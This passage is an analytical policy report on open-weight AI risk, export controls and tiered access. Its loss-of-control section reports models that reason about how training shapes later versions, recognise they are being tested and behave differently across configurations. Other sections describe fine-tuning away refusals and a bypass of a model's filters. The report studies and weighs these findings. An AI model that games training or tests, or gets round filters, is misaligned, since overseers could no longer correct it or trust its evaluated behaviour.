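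The US government also objects to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The Next Web reported that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The signatories of the July letter call distillation a common and legitimate technique, and want the government to deal with unlawful cases through targeted legal and commercial measures.

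*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) recommends competing with Chinese models by making safer American open-weight models a national priority. Ordinary users might well switch, as Mwebaze did in Uganda, but attackers would keep using whichever model had the weakest protections.

### China's draft export catalogue

China has gone further than the United States in one respect, because its draft rules treat publishing weights as an export. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. Twenty-three are in AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence to export the other 26.

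Xinhua reports that China's prohibited AI technologies include systems for generating and altering malicious code, while AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities are restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two more prohibited categories: the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. One industry researcher told the newspaper that "core" large models are prohibited and "important" ones are restricted. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also identifies the leading general models as a target.

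The draft has wide exceptions. It does not apply to technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, to hosted access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or to small models that run on a user's own device. But sending a restricted model abroad to run on someone else's servers would count as an export. A company that wanted to publish AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would grant almost immediately after filing. The ministry also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This would give members an advantage in obtaining technology, much like the preferential treatment that nuclear suppliers gave friendly countries.

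The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and prevent non-state groups from obtaining tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, gave a more commercial reason, telling Global Times that the catalogue can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. Either motive could lead Beijing to hold back the strongest weights, and both fit the exemption for hosted services, which let Chinese companies earn money abroad without giving up control. Hosted access would be the least useful kind for a ministry or clinic abroad that wanted independence.

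Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the ministries published the draft. They must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, requirements that fit poorly with a file anyone may download. Even so, *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. According to Yicai (2026), MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered some models it had not yet released. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the requirement was still in force.

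The consultation closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. So far, registration has given officials advance notice of releases without visibly stopping any. The first serious test may be a successor to GLM-5.3. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the proposal does not name that model, and its weights were public before the draft appeared. A later model might write malicious code as one ability among hundreds. The ministry's explanation does not make clear whether it would count as a prohibited technology, a restricted one, or an ordinary open-source release with an automatic licence. Under the strictest reading, officials could stop the strongest open-weight releases in the world without passing another law.

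### The value of delay and of joint restraint

Supporters of controls can accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread and still want to slow them down. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) argues that well-aimed export controls raise China's costs and lengthen its timelines, giving the United States time to tighten enforcement and build up supply among its allies. Its case is mainly about chips, where the evidence is better than for weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese computing power but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. These findings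 are compatible, because a control that fails to prevent a release can still delay it or make the released model weaker.

Schiffer, writing in Just Security in August 2026, agrees that export controls may gain time but doubts that they can decide who leads in AI when developers worldwide improve one another's models. This is a good objection to using controls to secure the lead in AI, but it matters less if the aim is to give hospitals six more months to repair their software.

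The value of a delay depends on how people use it. A government that does not use the time to strengthen its defences only postpones the harm. Six months is long enough to patch many of the vulnerabilities that a strong closed model has found, if the software's owners install the patches, but far too short to build vaccine factories or disease surveillance in countries that lack them.

China and the United States could delay the spread of dangerous open models for longer together than either could alone. If both kept their companies from publishing weights for models above an agreed level of danger, users would have no comparable open model to move to, at least until a developer elsewhere, such as Mistral, caught up. Nuclear exporters began to set common rules in the 1970s for a similar reason. In one way this agreement would be easier to check than a nuclear one, because a company cannot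 publish a model in secret, although a thief or a disgruntled employee could still leak one.

An agreement between the United States and China to limit open-weight releases would hurt Chinese companies more than the leading American laboratories. The American laboratories already keep their best models closed, and the agreement would remove their cheapest competitors. Chinese companies would lose the free releases that made them popular abroad. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, and access to advanced chips is an obvious candidate. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne, but neither limits releases. An agreement that did would also leave countries without a leading laboratory facing two suppliers acting together, which the Non-Aligned Movement has complained about in the nuclear trade for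 fifty years.

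## How much danger released weights add

Withholding a model's weights prevents harm only if releasing them would add to the harm that would happen anyway. Supporters and opponents of release disagree about this added harm more than about any other fact. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require comparing the world after a release with the same world without it. Researchers estimate it from tests of what models can do and from records of how people have used them.

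### Calculating marginal risk

In its simplest form, the marginal risk of a release is the product of three numbers:

marginal risk = attempts × change in the chance of success × harm per success

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 gangs a year try to shut down a hospital network, and that each success costs 5 million dollars. With existing tools 2 per cent of them succeed, and a new open-weight model would raise that to 6 per cent. The release adds 200 × 0.04 × 5 million, or 40 million dollars a year. Now suppose the gangs can already download a similar model, with which 5 per cent succeed. The same release adds 200 × 0.01 × 5 million, or 10 million. Hospitals lose 60 million dollars a year in both cases, but in the second case the earlier model accounts for 30 million of the 40 million increase over existing tools alone.

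The formula assumes that a release changes only the attackers' chance of success. A release may also attract new attackers or help hospitals defend themselves, and the last two rows of the table allow for these effects.

| Situation (invented figures) | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Yearly harm | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model is available | 200 | 2% → 6% | $20m → $60m | +$40m |
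| A similar model is already available | 200 | 5% → 6% | $50m → $60m | +$10m |
| The same, but the release attracts 100 more gangs | 200 → 300 | 5% → 6% | $50m → $90m | +$40m |
| A similar model is available, and hospitals use the new one to repair flaws first | 200 | 5% → 4% | $50m → $40m | −$10m |

People who agree about how capable a model is can therefore still disagree about whether its release does any net harm.

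The harm a release adds also depends on how soon a rival would have published an equivalent model, and strong open-weight models now follow one another within months. If a rival would have done so three months later, the release in the first row adds only three months of harm, or 10 million dollars. The hospitals' losses still rise, even though every developer can make this argument about its rivals.

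The danger that released weights add should be measured against what a criminal can get from a closed model. That may be much less than the model is capable of, because its provider can refuse requests and close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers can study an open model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so releasing weights can also weaken closed models' safeguards.

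### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

Developers often test a model in the form they release and report how often it refuses dangerous requests. This is a poor measure of an open-weight model's danger, since users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the company's gpt-oss. They had access to OpenAI's best training methods. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

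Their first altered copy refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. They then trained copies to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking, and compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well, but human experts were better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The hacking copy did not beat o3 on any test. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

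OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for concluding that the company could release the model. Even the hostile versions stayed below "High", and another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. The second reason is an argument from marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone because small increases add up over successive releases, and they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

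The researchers did not give rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those models, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But their own training data were limited, and a better-equipped attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than they did. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that it measured danger against "a moving target" and without outside oversight.

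Newer models have made the study's hacking result out of date. It compared against the open-weight models R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which are now old. Eleven months after the study, Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated network on its own. The study's method is still useful, but the American government's testers did not apply it to GLM-5.2. They left the model's own protections in place, so an attacker could get at least as much from it as they did.

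### Biology

Open-weight models contain a lot of knowledge about biology. DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. These figures come from a Chinese summary, on the news site Huxiu, of a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. R1 dates from January 2025, and much stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

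Some open-weight models also readily answer sensitive biological questions. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer such questions than other Chinese models did, but far more than American ones. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

Neither result shows that anyone is more likely to succeed in making a pathogen. Making one also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and someone who has read an accurate answer can still fail in the lab. Exam scores are therefore a poor substitute for the second term in the formula.

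Another difficulty is that the harm could be so large that even a small increase in its probability matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one group a year tries to start an epidemic that would kill a million people. If a model raises the group's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or a thousand expected deaths a year. No experiment of practical size could detect such a small change. A cautious person can therefore accept every reassuring test result and still object to the release, though a sceptic can reply that the same reasoning would be grounds for objecting to a good microbiology textbook.

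A developer might avoid the problem by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with weapons-related biology filtered out. Their stricter filter removed all documents flagged by keyword, about 8 per cent of the total. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classed as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the models trained on filtered text did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

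The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of the missing material. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier protections, which developers add to a finished model, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. One of them also failed after further training on harmless encyclopaedia text, so a well-meaning user could remove it by accident.

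A filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in a passage. Adding a second kind of protection helped, but no combination withstood the strongest attack they tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. That point is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a project that requires combining hundreds of them, where a strong model would help most.

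The result also may not apply to today's largest models. The experimental models had 6.9 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion, more than 400 times as many. A larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only some of the relevant text achieves little. The company roughly halved several sets of biology text in the training data for gpt-oss, but the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

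Defenders gain less from open weights in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that finds a software flaw can often suggest a repair that the owner can install the same day. Open models may help laboratories design tests and treatments for a dangerous virus, but those still need trials, factories and clinics. Most legitimate biologists also work for institutions that could vouch for them, so they need unmonitored weights less than a small security team does.

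Filtering training data is the most promising way to keep biological risk low while still publishing weights. The case for withholding a model's weights because of biological risk is strongest when its developer has neither filtered the data thoroughly nor tested a version modified for misuse.

### Hacking

Testers can measure hacking more directly, by having a model attack a copy of a real program and checking whether the attack works. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Testers give the model each flaw, and it must turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking full control.

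Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. K3 never took full control in 41 tries, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of them by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 had no verified success in Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

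K3 was a rapid advance on its predecessors. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in hacking. In spring 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still well behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) estimated its score on difficult hacking puzzles at 32 per cent, against 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models overall. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private, put the lag at eight months.

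Developers' own scores therefore need some caution, including the most worrying figure for an open-weight model. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In July CAISI had measured 57.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability. If the figures are comparable, anyone could download nearly the same skill at building exploits within five months of that restriction. They may not be comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent in one government test and 24 per cent in another. Still, AISI's summer warning against assuming that open models would repeat the April jump now looks less reassuring than it did after the test of K3.

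K3.1 Pro shows how marginal risk depends on earlier releases. Moonshot says it reduced the model's hacking ability. If it did, publishing the weights in November gave attackers little beyond what they already had in GLM-5.3, which had been available to download since August.

These tests measure the models' ability better than they measure what criminals can obtain. The testers switched off the outer protections of the American closed models to measure their full skill, but the public gets those models with the protections on. K3 may therefore be the best attacking tool available to a criminal whom the closed providers turn away, even though it is far from the best in existence. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an attack when the task stated no criminal purpose.

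Open models can also make repeated attempts cheaper. At the developers' listed prices, AISI paid about 85 dollars for one long run of the network attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It estimated that the same run would cost 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far. Cheap runs make unreliable models more useful because attackers can afford more attempts. If a model has a one in ten chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker who tries twenty times has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

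But real networks have defenders, and nineteen failures may alert them. Wallace and colleagues made the same distinction about gpt-oss. They estimated that it would need 367 tries at each of their professional-level challenges to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws can fail that many times unnoticed, but an intruder in a live network would probably be detected first. The added danger is therefore greatest for organisations that do not monitor their networks.

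Defenders also search downloaded code for flaws, so they get the same advantage. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a register of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Open models may also be closer to the best closed ones at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 was well behind those models on ExploitBench.

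Whether a release makes hospitals safer, as in the last row of the table, depends largely on whether defenders or attackers act first. A software company with a security team can use the model to search its own code for flaws as soon as the weights are released. A clinic that uses the software has to wait for the patch and then install it, and attackers can study the published patch to learn where the flaw was. Open weights probably help well-staffed defenders and hurt organisations that install patches late, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

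### Recorded misuse

Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open weights, and the cases known since then are small. Investigators should have found some trace of great harm if open weights had already caused it.

That month Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, a malicious program emailed to government offices. It used an open-weight Qwen model to write the commands that searched an infected computer for information and documents. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The commands were routine, and a programmer could have written them in advance, so the model probably added little. The program also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, and Hugging Face could cut off its access.

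In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss on a local machine to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it showed that such an attack was technically possible, but not that criminals were carrying it out.

The record of misuse is thin, which could mean that misuse is rare or that it is common but hard to detect. In November 2025, Anthropic could describe how a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about thirty organisations because the requests passed through its own systems. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has a record of the requests. Victims see the intrusion but usually cannot tell whether a model was used, or which one. There has also been too little time to learn much about the strongest models, since the weights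 of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released only in July and August 2026.

The absence of disasters after earlier open-weight releases is evidence against predictions that each would quickly lead to one. It is much weaker evidence about biological risk, because attempted attacks are so rare that several years would probably pass without one even if the risk had risen considerably.

### Loss of control

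The evidence on loss of control comes almost entirely from models' behaviour in tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a serious loss of control requires a model that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and runs in a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 the report found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow such an event. It based this judgement partly on AI agents' continued failures at long tasks. Agents have since improved quickly at such tasks, as Kimi K3's completion of a 32-step attack showed.

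In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. It reported that the open-weight model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will affect later versions. The model appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model that behaves well in training to avoid being changed would be hard to correct.

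Apollo observed only occasional reasoning, and in the cases it described the model seemed to be on its developers' side. Nobody has yet shown that GLM-5.3 successfully resisted a correction, or that any user suffered harm as a result. The finding concerns the second of the three conditions and is a reason to test for the others.

An audit of Kimi K3 by Anzen Research raises a more practical problem for open release, because the model's rate of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations. The model also recognised almost every time that it was in a test, even when it did nothing wrong. A company that hosts its own model can test one configuration and keep it, but thousands of people who hold the weights will choose their own, and an audit of two configurations is weak evidence about the rest. Some of Anzen's figures also reflect the filters of the service through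 which it reached the model, so they do not describe the weights alone.

In a November report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly finds that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committee is making a case against a foreign competitor, but the concern applies to any model that can detect a test. Open weights help with this because outsiders can repeat an audit without the developer's permission.

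### Findings that would change the estimates

An experiment with people would do more to settle the question of biological risk than another test of models alone. Researchers could ask novices to carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen. One group would use an open-weight model without its protections, another a hosted model with them, and a third only a search engine. If the first group did clearly better, defenders of release could no longer argue that the model adds nothing to what people already have. If it did no better, the case for withholding that model over biological risk would be much weaker, although the trial could still miss a very small increase in the risk of an epidemic. Methods for such experiments are still developing. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices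 for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities.

Supporters of withholding weights should also worry less if data filtering proved effective in a model as large as K3.1 Pro, even when users could search for the missing facts. If the filtered model easily recovered the knowledge, the main technical hope for safe open release would fail, and advocates of such release would have to rely more on limiting access.

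The most useful evidence on hacking would come from investigations of real attacks and from records of how fast organisations install security patches. If investigators traced several serious intrusions to groups that had previously lacked the skill and had used downloaded models, that would support restriction. Openness would gain support if successful attacks on small organisations fell after strong open releases, especially if those organisations or their suppliers had used the models to find and fix security flaws.

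People who consider open release harmless would have reason to reconsider the risk of losing control if a downloaded model resisted correction or copied itself to other machines in ordinary use, and its operator could not stop it. Independent tests showing that the strongest open models accepted correction in many configurations, including after users had fine-tuned them, would give those who fear open release most reason to worry less. The testers would first need a way to keep the models from detecting the test.

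## Tiered access: how it works and how it can be withdrawn

Tiered access gives users different degrees of access depending on how dangerous the model is and how well they have been vetted. A single rule for every release will be too strict in some cases and too loose in others, because danger varies so much between models and between users of the same model. The tiers can apply to different models or to a single one. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the public with strong filters and to a small group of organisations with fewer.

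### Five tiers

| Tier | Who decides | What they check | What the user can do | What the user cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | The developer, within any national rules on release | The model, if anything; nobody checks the user | Run, alter and copy the model for as long as they like | Whatever the licence forbids, though this is hard to enforce |
| Weights held by vetted institutions | The developer, or a committee acting for it | The applicant's identity, purpose and computer security | Run, study and alter the model privately | Pass the weights on |
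| Hosted access with fine-tuning | The provider | The account and the training examples the user uploads | Adapt the model to their own tasks | Download the adapted model or keep it after the account closes |
| Hosted access with filters | The provider | Requests, answers and patterns of use | Ask for anything the filters allow | Alter the model or get help the filters block |
| Access for chosen organisations only | The provider, sometimes with its government | The organisation, its security and its purpose | Use abilities that filters keep from the public | Use the model outside the agreed purpose |

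Özcan and colleagues suggest the second tier for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Their examples are dbGaP and the UK Biobank, collections of genetic and medical data that admit only approved researchers and require them to follow security rules. A university with the weights could examine a model's inner workings, which a hosted service does not allow. But each additional institution that holds the weights makes a leak more likely. If 200 institutions each had a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 87 per cent. A single leak would make the weights public, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

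Hosted fine-tuning keeps the model's weights with the provider. The user uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and runs it for the user. A clinic could teach its translation assistant a local language this way. The provider has to screen the examples, because a handful of bad ones can remove a model's protections. Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, closed environments where researchers can experiment with a model without handling its weights.

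In the fourth tier, the provider checks each request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company does this for Claude Fable 5. Small AI systems called classifiers screen each exchange and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately has them block many probably harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still obtains nothing dangerous. When a request is blocked, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the filters, so a clinic using Fable would have to leave patients' words with a foreign company for that time.

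The last tier has the fewest users, but they get access to the most dangerous abilities. Its safety depends on choosing the right organisations, while the fourth tier's safety depends on the filters.

### Proposals for grading releases

Özcan and colleagues propose that the safer a model is shown to be, the more openly it could be released. A developer would have to show that a release was safe enough, for example with a safety case, which is a structured argument that uses evidence to support precise claims about a model. Government AI safety institutes would write the tests and thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and would coordinate across borders because people can download weights anywhere. A model's tier could change if, for instance, better tracing technology made a wider release safer. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never qualify for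 any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

Cheung and Wang describe two Chinese proposals. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, presented his in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under it, developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with the authorities. "Strategic and frontier" technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would release it only within a strictly controlled scope. Huang Li proposes a negative list that would bar the release of weights that people could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

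Chen sorts technologies into tiers by their importance to the Chinese state, while Özcan and colleagues grade models by the danger they pose to anyone. The two tests give the same result for a model that writes malicious code, but a model that designs excellent computer chips might be harmless and still count as core technology. Under Chen's scheme, proving that such a model was safe would not help a foreign user get it.

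Huang's list is closer to the European design because it names specific harms. But its entry on vulnerabilities is very broad. Finding flaws is an ordinary part of programming, so a literal reading would bar Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and probably every other strong coding model. The list would need a threshold based, for example, on how much a model adds to what existing tools can find.

Neither Chinese proposal was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August, but the draft export catalogue of October also separates prohibited technologies from restricted ones. Companies already offer different levels of access to their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its Qwen models but sells access to Qwen 3 Max, and ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

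A country without a leading laboratory would have little say in any of these schemes. Chen's scheme would leave the decision to Chinese regulators. Özcan and colleagues' would give much of it to safety institutes, which few developing countries have.

### Project Glasswing

The best-known working example of the narrowest tier is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest hacking models so they can fix their software before attackers get similar ones. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and roughly 50 partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

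Membership was at first limited to the United States. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain about the restriction. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were among those who demanded access. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

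On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each partner must first meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

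Emphasising damage of that size favours large suppliers in rich countries, though it makes sense when places are scarce, and repairs to widely used software protect people everywhere. Uganda has about 50 million people, so even an attack on a system that served all of them would fall far short of that figure. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 of the countries, which the Financial Times obtained from an unnamed source. Nine are in Europe or North America, and the others are Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. India is the only developing country among them, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations received access.

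Anthropic says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools. It had given about 200 of them access, at most one in a thousand.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the filtered version for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

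At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

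The government gave more than one reason. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials also told Anthropic that someone had found a way around Fable's protections. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

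Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the seriousness of the bypass on the day of the order. The company later reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the technique added almost no risk. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials could reasonably have asked what else people would find, given that one bypass had turned up within three days. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one official, who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

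A ban on foreign nationals was a poor solution to either problem. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the government could simply have removed a partner it doubted. The mismatch also made people suspicious of the government's motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that some observers believed the government was singling Anthropic out, and urges the Commerce Department to end the speculation by publicly explaining the threat.

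The government first restored access for some American users. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted listed "trusted partners" from the Mythos licence requirement, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Semafor counted more than 100 American companies and agencies on the list. The letter did not mention Fable. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

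Commerce lifted the order on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its protections, and computing power for official testing. On 30 June it was still working with the government to readmit Glasswing's foreign partners.

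The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access. Anthropic offered it in late May, but Techzine reports that the two sides then argued for months over the scope of that access, and that the export order added to the delay. The European Commission confirmed the agency's access to Mythos 5 in September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). ENISA may use the model only for defence.

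### The legal mechanism

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used such letters to stop American chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, but this one covered all foreign nationals.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The order could also apply to Anthropic's own engineers under the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside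 the United States as an export to that person's country.

Probably none of this covers hosted access. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. The law firm Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it.

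Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's most likely reply, that a rival can distil a model by asking it enough questions, so access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay disputes this because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though people can reconstruct source code from them with enough effort. The order therefore stretched export law to cover a model whose weights nobody outside Anthropic could access, although the same law generally exempts weights that anyone can download.

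The department's procedure was also disputed. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps in the 2018 act. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export controls bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

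### Reactions abroad

Fable had been public for three days, so few institutions can have depended on it. Foreign politicians were more alarmed by how easily a shutdown could happen again. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said more mildly that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to diversify.

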